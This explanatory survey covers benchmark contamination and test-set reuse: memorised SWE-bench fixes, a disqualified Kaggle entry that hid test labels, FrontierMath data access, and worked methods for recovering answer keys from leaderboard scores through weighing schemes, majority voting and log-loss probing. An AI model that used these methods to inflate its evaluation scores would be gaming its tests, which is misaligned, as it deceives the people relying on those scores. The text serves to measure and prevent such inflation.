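| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 selected tasks | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 newer bugs | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0 |

The 300 tasks for Gemini were those with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark.

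Most of the loss came from the new names. Rewording the bug reports barely changed the scores, while renaming alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. That might be because the new names are misleading. "QuerySet", for example, could become "LedgerSuite", which would confuse a human programmer too. Chen and colleagues respond that the disguise had no effect on the score for the newer bugs.

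The solve rate on the newer bugs is weak evidence, because GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110. If the disguise had reduced that number by the same fraction as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could hide a drop of that size. The number of steps is better evidence. With the disguise, the model took 76% more steps on the older bugs but only 8% more on the newer ones, so it had probably relied on knowledge of the older projects. Some of that knowledge is legitimate, since a working engineer would also know a popular library's layout.

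### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision to two problems, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

Faulty tests lower the score a model is likely to reach without having seen them. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the tasks, or 59.4%. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and others checked for features that the description didn't mention. OpenAI had picked tasks its model struggled with, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the full 500.

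Memorising the fixes in training raises a model's score. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash returned the corrected line of code when given only a task's ID. GPT-5 could see the real fixes and could have leaked them in its questions, so a separate judge model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

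OpenAI published examples but no count. Chen and colleagues did count, in a similar exercise where human experts revealed each bug description piece by piece to a model that couldn't see the code. For every model they tried, more than 65% of the tasks showed some sign of leakage. This standard is loose because naming the right file counts as a sign, and a model that knows the library might guess the file. On more than 18% of tasks, the model recalled part of the actual fix or its tests.

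The two problems also interact. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A model without that memory could write a sensible fix and still fail the tests.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The questioning does not detect run-time lookup, which Cursor found in most of the successful runs it audited on that benchmark.

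### Answers hidden in a contest entry

A contestant can deliberately show a model the tests, which often happens by accident in training. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, held a contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions. Contestants had to use a pet's listing to predict how quickly the pet would find a home. In April 2019, PetFinder.my (2019) congratulated the "well-deserved winners" among 2,000 teams. It awarded RM 100,000 in prizes and planned to use the winning solutions.

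Vice reported that Kaggle later disqualified the winning team for fraudulently obtaining and concealing test data. According to the software company DataRobot, the team had collected the outcomes for the hidden test animals from PetFinder.my's website. The team disguised these outcomes as random identifiers in its entry and kept the entry's accuracy low enough to be believable.

A plausible score therefore doesn't prove that an entry is honest. Keeping the test set private didn't prevent the cheating, because the pets' outcomes were public, as were the case reports behind the genomics test. Testing the entry on pets listed after the deadline would have exposed it, because the team couldn't have collected their outcomes in advance.

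### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems produced by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had the answers, with Epoch AI's knowledge. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%, when other models scored less than 2%. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public after the announcement, Fortune (2025) reported.

A contractor made the complaint in a LessWrong post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Mathematicians had written problems under strict secrecy without knowing who was paying, and many believed that no AI company would see their work. Tamay Besiroglu, replying for Epoch AI, called the lack of openness a mistake. He said the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding and data access, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's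 lead mathematician, thought the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later stated that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the solutions to all except a planned holdout of 50. The contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, but did not stop it from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company.

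Several commenters on the post thought that a promise not to train on the test did not address the main problem. A laboratory that can run a test whenever it likes can use the scores to choose between designs without training on any of the problems. This repeated scoring inflates the results, and none of the checks in this section would detect it, because the problems are not in the training data.

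Epoch AI's own test of o3 gave about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported. Dataconomy (2025) notes that the settings or the model version may have differed, and OpenAI's Mark Chen had said that the 25% needed very heavy computation, so the gap isn't evidence of contamination.

The holdout gives a more useful comparison. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the main set, Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, the hardest set, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI didn't have. Neither difference is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 it didn't have, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes that there is no evidence of over-fitting.

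That conclusion is fair, but the test could have caught only a large effect. With 53 problems in the main holdout, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 15 points. The comparison also assumes that the held-out problems are as hard as the others, and the Tier 4 results suggest that they may be easier. All these figures come from the original version of the benchmark. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI released a revision in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

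### When contamination moves a score by only a few points

One could object that contamination rarely matters much, because a model would have solved many of the leaked items anyway. A rough formula shows when this is right:

inflation = share of items memorised × share of those the model would otherwise fail

Suppose a model remembers the fixes for 18% of a benchmark, close to what Chen and colleagues found. Memory adds at most 5.4 percentage points to its score if it could have solved 70% of those tasks unaided, but up to 12.6 if it could have solved only 30%. The objection therefore holds best for strong models on tests that are fairly easy for them. Consistent with this, the strongest model in the disguise experiment, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, lost the least.

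The formula covers only memorised items, so it doesn't work for paraphrases, which can also raise scores on items that the model never saw in any form. A small effect can still mislead someone choosing between two similar models. GPT-5.4-mini led GPT-5.1 by 2.2 points on the original SWE-bench Verified but trailed by 0.6 on the disguised version. The best score on the original benchmark rose by 6.0 points in the six months before OpenAI stopped using it, slightly less than the 6.2 points that GPT-5.2 gained from the 31 nearly impossible tasks it solved.

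## Calculating how much repeated scores reveal

A laboratory that never sees a test question can still learn about the test from its scores. How much it learns depends on how many submissions it can make and how precisely the evaluator reports the scores. For simple tests, one can calculate this amount.

In most of the calculations below, the test has n yes-or-no questions, each submission contains n answers, and the evaluator returns the share that are correct. The optimizer has no ability to answer the questions, so it would score 50% on fresh ones, and anything it scores above that on the test is a generalization gap.

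### Why a single held-out score is sound

Developers usually keep some data out of training and test the finished model on it. The score is then an average of n independent results, and such an average is unlikely to be far from the model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the whole population the items came from. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives

P(|score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n).

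With 1,000 items, the score is within 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy at least 95% of the time.

A developer can use one test for many submissions if the developer finalizes all of them before seeing any score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on contest leaderboards, gives the bound for k such submissions, which is the same expression multiplied by k. With 1,000 submissions, every score is within 7.3 points of the truth at the same level of confidence, and with a million the margin is only 9.4 points.

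The inequality assumes that the submission doesn't depend on which items are in the test. An adaptive query breaks that assumption because it depends on earlier scores from those same items. An honest analyst can break it too. In a simulation known as Freedman's paradox, the analyst picks the variables that seem related to an outcome, then fits a model to those variables using the same data. The model shows significant relationships even when none exist.

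*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) calculates how much more data adaptive queries require. If the optimizer fixes m queries in advance, the test needs a number of items proportional to log m. If the optimizer chooses them adaptively and the evaluator returns exact averages, the number can grow in proportion to m. One round of adaptivity is enough to cause this faster growth. The optimizer writes all but one of its submissions in advance, uses their scores to reconstruct most of the data, and then writes the last submission to fit that data.

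### Recovering an answer key from exact scores

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the evaluator reports exact accuracy. The optimizer first answers "no" to everything, and the score shows how many correct answers are "no". It then changes one answer at a time to "yes". The score rises by 0.1 percentage points if the correct answer is "yes" and falls by the same amount if it is "no". After 999 changes, the optimizer can work out the last answer from the total number of "no" answers, so it has the complete key after 1,000 submissions without having read a question.

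A score can take 1,001 different values, but with this method the optimizer only learns whether it went up or down. It can learn more from each score by changing several answers at once. The task then resembles a puzzle that Shapiro and Fine posed in 1960, in which the solver must find the counterfeit coins in a pile with as few weighings as possible, using a scale that shows exact weight. Scoring a sheet that answers "yes" to one group of questions and "no" to the rest is like weighing a group of coins. Comparing its score with that of an all-"no" sheet reveals how many questions in the group have "yes" as the correct answer.

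Three weighings are enough to find the answers to four questions. The optimizer weighs questions 1, 2 and 4 together, then 1, 3 and 4, then 2, 3 and 4, and adds the three counts. Questions 1, 2 and 3 each appear in two weighings and question 4 in all three, so the sum is odd only if the answer to question 4 is "yes". If the counts are 2, 1 and 2, for example, the sum is 5, so question 4 is a "yes". Subtracting it from each count leaves one "yes" among questions 1 and 2, none among 1 and 3, and one among 2 and 3, so the other "yes" is question 2. Dividing 1,000 questions into 250 groups of four reduces the number of submissions from 1,000 to 751.

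Larger groups save more submissions. *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) describes a scheme, published by Lindström in the 1960s, that needs 255 weighings for 1,024 coins. For 1,000 questions it needs 252 weighings, or 253 submissions including the all-"no" sheet. For n questions, the number of weighings approaches 2n/log₂ n as n grows. That formula gives about 200 for 1,000 questions, but it is accurate only for much larger tests.

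No method can recover a key of 1,000 unknown answers in fewer than about 100 submissions. A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so the key contains up to 1,000 bits. A score with 1,001 possible values carries at most log₂(1001), or 9.97 bits, and 1,000 divided by 9.97 is just over 100. The limit is higher for sheets fixed in advance, because most of them score close to 50%, and a score that predictable carries only five or six bits. Kjos-Hanssen's bound then gives at least 180 submissions. *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (Martinsson, 2022) describes it as an open question how far choosing each weighing based on earlier results could close the gap between the two limits.

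| How the optimizer learns 1,000 yes-or-no answers | Scored submissions |
|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 1,000 |
| Groups of four | 751 |
| Lindström's scheme | 253 |
| Lower limit, all sheets fixed in advance | 180 |
| Lower limit, any method | 101 |
| Reading the answer file | 0 |

After recovering the key, the optimizer needs one more submission to score 100%. An optimizer that sees exact scores can therefore reach the same result as one that reads the answer file, but only after many submissions. At five submissions a day, a limit Kaggle has used, Lindström's scheme would take 51 days and the one-at-a-time method would take 200.

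The optimizer can write all the sheets in Lindström's scheme before it sees a score, so an evaluator who holds back the scores and releases them all together reveals just as much, unless no later submission counts. The sheets can also be random. Martinsson cites a result by Erdős and Rényi that about 3.2n/log₂ n random weighings usually identify every coin, or roughly 320 weighings for 1,000 questions. But working out a key from an arbitrary set of sheets and scores is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Lindström's groups have a structure that makes them easy to decode.

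These numbers apply to questions with two possible answers. Four options double the information in the key and roughly double the number of submissions needed. Open-ended answers are much better protected. Martinsson shows that the minimum number of submissions includes a term that grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, because the optimizer can't use the score to distinguish between two answers it has never tried. If the answer is a ten-digit number or a working program, the optimizer has to produce it before the score can confirm it.

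### Raising a score by majority vote

Weighing schemes need exact scores. If the evaluator rounds to the nearest percentage point, changing one answer out of 1,000 usually doesn't change the reported score. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that still works with rounded scores. The optimizer submits k random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least half, and answers each question as the majority of the kept sheets do.

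A variant that uses every sheet is easier to analyse. When a sheet scores below half, the optimizer inverts all its answers, which puts it above half. A random sheet gets about n/2 answers right, with a standard deviation of √n/2. After the inversions, the average sheet has about 0.4·√n more right answers than n/2, so the chance that any particular answer is right is

1/2 + 0.4/√n.

For a test of 10,000 questions this is only 50.4%. The majority vote adds up these small advantages. Count each right vote on a question as +1 and each wrong vote as −1. Over k sheets the total has a mean of about 0.8·k/√n and a standard deviation of about √k, and the majority is right when the total is positive. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

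visible accuracy ≈ Φ(0.8·√(k/n)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. With 10,000 questions, 100 submissions give 53%, 1,000 give 60% and 10,000 give 79%. Accuracy on fresh questions stays at 50% throughout, because the sheets were random and the scores contain no information about questions outside the test. Blum and Hardt's original version discards about half the sheets, so it reaches about 57% with 1,000 submissions.

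Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a contest with 12,000 labels, of which the public leaderboard used 4,000. Accuracy rose on those 4,000 and stayed close to chance on the other 8,000. They also proved that the attack works whenever the reported scores are within 1/√n of the exact ones, where n is the number of labels used for scoring, or within 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which would be too fine to prevent the attack on any test with fewer than ten billion labels.

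Lindström's scheme makes better use of exact scores than majority voting does. On the same 10,000 questions, 1,000 submissions under the scheme would recover nearly half the key, and guessing the rest would bring the share of correct answers to about 75%. The majority attack matters more in practice because it still works when scores are rounded and resembles ordinary development, in which people try variants, keep the ones that score well and combine them.

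An optimizer with some real ability can aim the attack at the questions it is unsure about. Suppose two models each score 80% on the 10,000 questions and disagree on 2,000 of them. Exactly one model is right on each disputed question, so random mixtures of their answers score about 50% there. With n = 2,000 and k = 1,000, the formula gives 71% on the disputed questions, which raises the overall score from 80% to about 84.3%. The mixture would still score 80% on fresh questions.

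### Labels recovered from a Kaggle leaderboard

Contests that ask for probabilities instead of single answers often score entries by log-loss, the average of −ln p over all items, where p is the probability the contestant gave to the correct answer. A perfect entry scores 0. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used this score to recover all the labels in a real contest.

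The contest, run on Kaggle for Intel and MobileODT, was to write software that sorts images of the cervix into three classes to guide treatment. In the first stage, contestants could make five submissions a day, and Kaggle returned the log-loss on all 512 test images. Whitehill never trained a model or downloaded the images. After 98 rounds, Whitehill's entry had a log-loss of 0.00000 and ranked fourth of 848, tied with several other contestants who may or may not have earned their perfect scores honestly.

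Log-loss is easy to exploit because contestants control how much each item adds to the total. Suppose a contestant gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.6 on another. The first adds 0.11 to the total if the answer is "yes" and 2.30 if it is "no". The second adds 0.51 for "yes" and 0.92 for "no". The four possible totals are 0.62, 1.02, 2.81 and 3.22, so a single total identifies both answers. An accuracy score of one out of two would leave the contestant unsure which answer was right.

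Whitehill recovered up to six labels per submission in this way. Six labels with three classes have 729 possible combinations, and each needs a total that the contestant can tell apart from the others. Seven labels have 2,187 combinations, and Whitehill found no set of probabilities that kept their totals far enough apart.

At that precision, a log-loss score didn't carry much more information than an accuracy score could have. A log-loss score that reveals six three-way labels gives 9.5 bits, while an accuracy score on 512 images can give up to 9.0. Recovering the whole key from accuracy would take at least 91 submissions in theory, and about 180 with known schemes, estimated from the leading term in their formula. With log-loss, a simple method came close to the theoretical minimum for accuracy.

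Greater precision widens the difference, because accuracy on n questions has at most n + 1 possible values. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proved that one log-loss score with unlimited precision reveals every label. The method assigns each item a different prime number, and the score encodes the product of the primes assigned to positive items. A product of 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11, would mean that the items assigned 3, 5 and 11 are positive. With limited precision the contestant needs more submissions, but the number falls rapidly as precision increases. The paper also gives methods that recover every label when the evaluator adds errors of limited size to the scores.

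Coarser rounding weakens the attack. Whitehill simulated a harder contest in which the evaluator scored a fixed but unknown quarter of 2,048 items, and measured the share of the scored items' labels that the attacker inferred correctly. With three classes, guessing would get 33.3% right.

| Decimal places in the reported log-loss | Labels inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| 5 | 93.6% |
| 4 | 78.7% |
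| 3 | 59.4% |
| 2 | 47.8% |
| 1 | 38.8% |

The organisers of the cervical screening contest based the final ranking, and the $100,000 prize money, on a larger test set. Whitehill's entry gave equal probabilities to the new images and fell to 225th. It might have fallen further if the final test hadn't included the original 512 images, whose labels Whitehill already had. Whitehill recommends judging contestants only on items the leaderboard has never scored.

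### How many adaptive queries a test can support

The attacks above rely on exact or nearly exact scores. An evaluator could return less accurate scores, and theorists have studied how much this can help. In their model, the evaluator holds n items drawn from a population and answers questions about averages over that population, such as a model's true accuracy. Each answer must be within a fixed tolerance of the true average, even if the person asking chooses every question based on earlier answers.

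Dwork and colleagues showed that if the evaluator adds independent random noise to each exact average, the number of adaptive queries it can answer accurately grows roughly as n² instead of n. The noise hides the influence of any single item, a property known as differential privacy, so an optimizer can't fit its submissions to individual items. Dwork and colleagues also found a method that can answer exponentially many queries, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of features describing each item.

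That left open whether an efficient method could accurately answer far more than n² adaptive queries. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient method can stay accurate for more than about n³. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered that limit to about n², so simply adding noise is close to the best an efficient evaluator can do.

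Both proofs construct an analyst who works out which items the evaluator holds. The main tool is a fingerprinting code, which a film company can use to trace pirated copies. The company gives each customer a slightly different copy, and the code identifies at least one culprit even if several combine their copies. Here the evaluator's items correspond to the culprits, and its answers correspond to the pirated copy. In Hardt and Ullman's version, the analyst uses about n² queries to identify one item, removes it from later queries and starts again. Once only a few items remain unidentified, the analyst can easily find a question on which the evaluator's answer is badly wrong. Encryption keeps the evaluator from learning anything about the population from the questions.

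The results depend on several assumptions. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, must exist. Most cryptography also assumes this, but nobody has proved it. The items must have many features relative to their number, since otherwise a sample would soon cover the whole population. The analyst must also know the population in advance and be trying to make the evaluator fail. Steinke and Ullman have a version that requires no cryptographic assumption and holds even for an evaluator with unlimited computing power, but it requires items with about n² features.

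A laboratory tuning a model is rarely such an opponent, so ordinary development won't necessarily ruin a test once the number of scores reaches the n² limit. The limit rules out a general guarantee, but an evaluator can still work around it by promising less. Leaderboard methods such as the Ladder and Thresholdout do this by restricting what they release.

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, propose an even simpler restriction for researchers who want to confirm a few hypotheses. The evaluator answers only "pass" or "fail", and the researcher stops after a few passes. They compare the number of queries that each approach can support:

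| Feedback | Queries supported by n items |
|---|---|
| Exact scores, queries fixed in advance | exponential in n |
| Exact scores, adaptive queries | proportional to n |
| Noisy or restricted scores, adaptive queries | about n² |
| Pass or fail only, stopping after a few passes | exponential in n |

For the third row, Nakkiran and Błasiok count only queries that overfit the researcher's own data, because the method they describe reveals very little about the others.

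### Limiting the gap by counting bits

The growth rates in that table leave out constants, so an evaluator can't use them to calculate how ten more scores would affect a test of 1,000 items. The evaluator can get a number by counting the bits of feedback instead.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a short argument for this. An optimizer that has received b bits of feedback has seen one of at most 2ᵇ possible sequences of feedback, so it has at most 2ᵇ possible next submissions. It could have listed them all before the first score, so the bound for submissions fixed in advance applies with k = 2ᵇ. Ten bits are equivalent to 1,024 fixed submissions, so with 1,000 items the next score is within 7.3 points of the submission's true score with 95% confidence. After 100 bits the margin is 19 points.

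Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, measure the information that the optimizer uses instead of everything it receives. They use mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended their result. If each item's score lies between 0 and 1, and I is the mutual information between the test items and the final submission, then

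expected gap ≤ √(I / 2n).

The expected gap is an average over all the tests the evaluator could have drawn. I is measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. If the optimizer knows nothing about the test except the scores it receives, the submission can't contain more information about the items than those scores provided, so the number of bits of feedback sets an upper limit on I.

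| Feedback | Largest expected gap, 1,000 items | Largest expected gap, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10 bits | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 100 bits | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.59 | 0.19 |

An exact accuracy score on 1,000 items carries just under 10 bits. The bound therefore allows an expected gap of up to 0.06 in the next submission after one score, and up to 0.19 after ten. At 1,000 bits, the bound no longer limits the gap on a yes-or-no test of that size, since even the full answer key produces a gap of only 0.5.

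Individual scores can be off even when the expected gap is zero, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Xu and Raginsky also bound the average size of the gap in either direction, which adds 0.69 to I. With 1,000 items and no feedback, this bound is 0.019, which allows for chance variation in which items are drawn.

The majority attack comes fairly close to the limit. It uses only whether each sheet scored above or below half, which is at most one bit of information per sheet, so reducing each score to that bit wouldn't stop it. With 1,000 submissions on 10,000 questions, the optimizer uses at most 1,000 bits. The bound for 1,000 bits is a gap of 0.19, and the attack produces a gap of 0.10.

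Pass-or-fail answers are safer in Nakkiran and Błasiok's scheme than in the majority attack because nearly all of them are "fail". If a researcher stops at the first pass, 1,000 attempts have only about 1,000 possible outcomes, one for each point at which the pass could come, so the whole sequence carries about 10 bits. In the majority attack, each sheet is equally likely to score above or below the threshold, so 1,000 answers can carry 1,000 bits.

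How the optimizer uses the scores also matters. Suppose it submits 1,000 random sheets, as before, but picks the best one instead of combining them. The test affects only which of the 1,000 sheets it picks, so the choice reveals at most about 10 bits of information on the test. On 10,000 questions, the expected score of the best sheet is then at most 51.9%, compared with 60% for the majority vote from the same scores. Russo and Zou point out that when picking the largest of a set of independent, normally distributed estimates, the bound becomes nearly exact as the number of estimates grows.

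The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that finishes 1,000 models, scores them all on a test of 10,000 items and publishes the best score. Selection alone inflates that score by less than two points on average, no matter how the models differ. This limit no longer applies if the laboratory uses each score to decide how to build the next model, because the final model may then depend on the whole sequence of scores.

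The bound counts only information that arrives through the scores. If the optimizer has also read test items, or a model saw them in training, the information term I can be much larger than the amount the scores carry. The actual gap may also be smaller than the bound, because a developer may use the same feedback to make a model that really is better. To guarantee an expected gap below two points on 1,000 items, an evaluator could release only about one bit in total. A single exact score already exceeds that, so for most benchmarks evaluators can find out how much reuse has inflated the scores only by measuring it.

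## Estimating how much reuse of a test set inflates scores

An optimizer with no ability can gain ten points on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions by combining 1,000 scores. Researchers have also reused some tests for years without trying to game them. Several groups have measured how much of the progress on those tests disappears on fresh ones. On large tests, the loss is usually a point or two, or too small to detect.

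### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs, with 10 and 1,000 classes respectively. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning image classifiers against the same test images. The labels were public, so only convention stopped anyone from training on them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original image sources and labelling instructions. They then ran classifiers from the whole period on both the old and new images.

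Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. For the best ImageNet classifier, the drop equaled about five years of progress.

If overfitting had caused these drops, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because researchers had tuned them against the test for longest. In fact they tended to lose less. On ImageNet, the results fit the line

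new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old images was worth slightly more than a point on the new ones. From AlexNet, an influential early network, to the highest-scoring classifier in the study, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new. The slope for CIFAR-10 was 1.69. That is weaker evidence than it looks, since the best CIFAR-10 classifiers already scored 98% on the old images and had little room to gain there. But strong overfitting would have flattened the line, and neither line flattened.

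### Why scores can drop without overfitting

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts:

drop = overfitting to the old items + difference in difficulty + chance.

With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about a point at most. To study difficulty, they used the share of crowd workers who agreed that an image showed its class, which they call its selection frequency. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test, all with correctly labelled images:

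| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of images alone moved accuracy by about 14 points, which is more than the drop they were trying to explain.

The first version was supposed to be as hard as the original, but the difficulty was hard to match. Only about ten workers rated each image, so some images got a high frequency by luck and were harder than they appeared. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

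Those 3.6 points are a rough ceiling on how much reuse had inflated ImageNet scores. Some of that may be real inflation, because Recht and colleagues concede that their method can't detect overfitting that affects every classifier equally. Such overfitting would make all the scores too high but wouldn't mislead anyone choosing between classifiers. Any parallel test written later, including GSM1k, has the same limitation.

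### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's contests mostly avoid this difficulty. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public and a private part, shows contestants their public scores throughout, and reveals the private scores only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

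In 29 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference was within about two points, and these differences were roughly symmetric around zero. In the other five, either the split wasn't random or the test set was effectively tiny. One test set had about 4,000 recordings, but they came from only seven people.

An average over all submissions could hide overfitting among the best ones, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10%. The table gives their results for the four largest contests scored by accuracy. For comparison, the fourth column shows how much a single optimizer would gain from the majority-vote attack with the same number of submissions on a yes-or-no test of the same size.

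| Contest | Submissions | Public test items | Gap from majority voting | Measured gap, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 12 points | close to 0 |
| Allstate purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 20 points | about 1 point |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 49 points | about −1 point |
| Cdiscount images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 3 points | close to 0 |

The comparison exaggerates the danger, because many teams made these submissions and no team could pool all the scores. Even so, it is striking that the top entries in the speech contest did slightly better on the private part, because the public test was small enough for an attacker to recover almost completely.

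The results showed signs of mild overfitting. Gaps too large to be explained by chance were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which were the least adapted to the test. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test that people will reuse.

Other Kaggle data are consistent with this. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest and found that the leading entries did slightly worse on the public part than on the private part. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of contests, finds that public and private scores generally move together, though both vary considerably.

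A contest to detect the Higgs boson in physics data is an exception. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes how Luboš Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. The team said it had "played" the leaderboard by semi-automatically adjusting parameters to improve its public score. That score had a sharp peak that was missing from the team's private score, which suggests overfitting more strongly than the fall in rank does, because chance can reorder entries that are nearly equal.

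These estimates do not rule out a lone attacker. Whitehill's perfect cervical-screening entry was one of 848, so it would hardly have changed an average over the whole contest.

### Why ordinary reuse does so little damage

One explanation is that researchers submit similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, both classifiers were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images, whereas they would have matched on 62% if their errors had been unrelated. If one classifier's score is close to its true accuracy, another that fails on nearly the same images can't have been much luckier.

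Allowing for similarity between classifiers makes the guarantee only moderately stronger. With 50,000 images, standard theory allows about 257,000 classifiers, all fixed in advance, before the risk that any score is off by more than a percentage point reaches 5%. Similarity multiplies that number by about four. Networks found by automated search are also similar. Mania and colleagues took 20 random networks from a search on CIFAR-10 and found that pairs of them agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% if their errors had been unrelated. But similarity can't protect a test from an optimizer that submits random answer sheets, because those needn't resemble one another.

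Another explanation is that many tests offer more than two possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that extra classes make overfitting harder, and by more than the extra information in each label would suggest. On 50,000 items, the scores of random answer sheets have a standard deviation of 0.22 points with two classes but only 0.014 points with 1,000, so an attacker learns much less from each score. But this can't be the main reason for the Kaggle results, because forty of the contests used AUC, a measure usually applied to yes-or-no predictions, and most of those showed little overfitting too. Extra classes also give less protection against an attacker with a good classifier, who can rule out most of the wrong answers before starting.

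The third explanation is that researchers use far less information than the scores contain. They usually keep a change if it beats their best result so far and otherwise discard it, without studying how badly it failed. This would explain why the Higgs team, which did tune to the score, is an exception. Recht and colleagues couldn't tell from their data which explanation was right, but experiments with AI agents can test this one directly, because the experimenter controls what the agent sees.

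### Research agents that see only their scores

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus eight machine-learning tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predicting income from census data. Each agent trained models for up to several hundred rounds and received a score on validation data, which are labelled examples set aside for comparing models. The agent couldn't open these examples. On all eight tasks, the validation score stayed close to the score on another set that the agent got no feedback on.

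The researchers then cut the feedback to one bit per submission, telling the agent only whether it had beaten its best model so far. The agents did at least as well as before. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible feedback sequences up to the last improvement, or 24 bits of information. On a test set of 5,000 items, this means the score is within 4.7 points of its true value, with 95% confidence. The researchers measured gaps of 0 to 1.9 points on the five classification tasks.

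The winning strategies were also simple. A second agent summarised each one in 32 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from the summary and the training data. For 38 of 41 models, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original validation result or beat it. A summary that short can name a type of network and a few settings, but it has little room for facts about particular test items.

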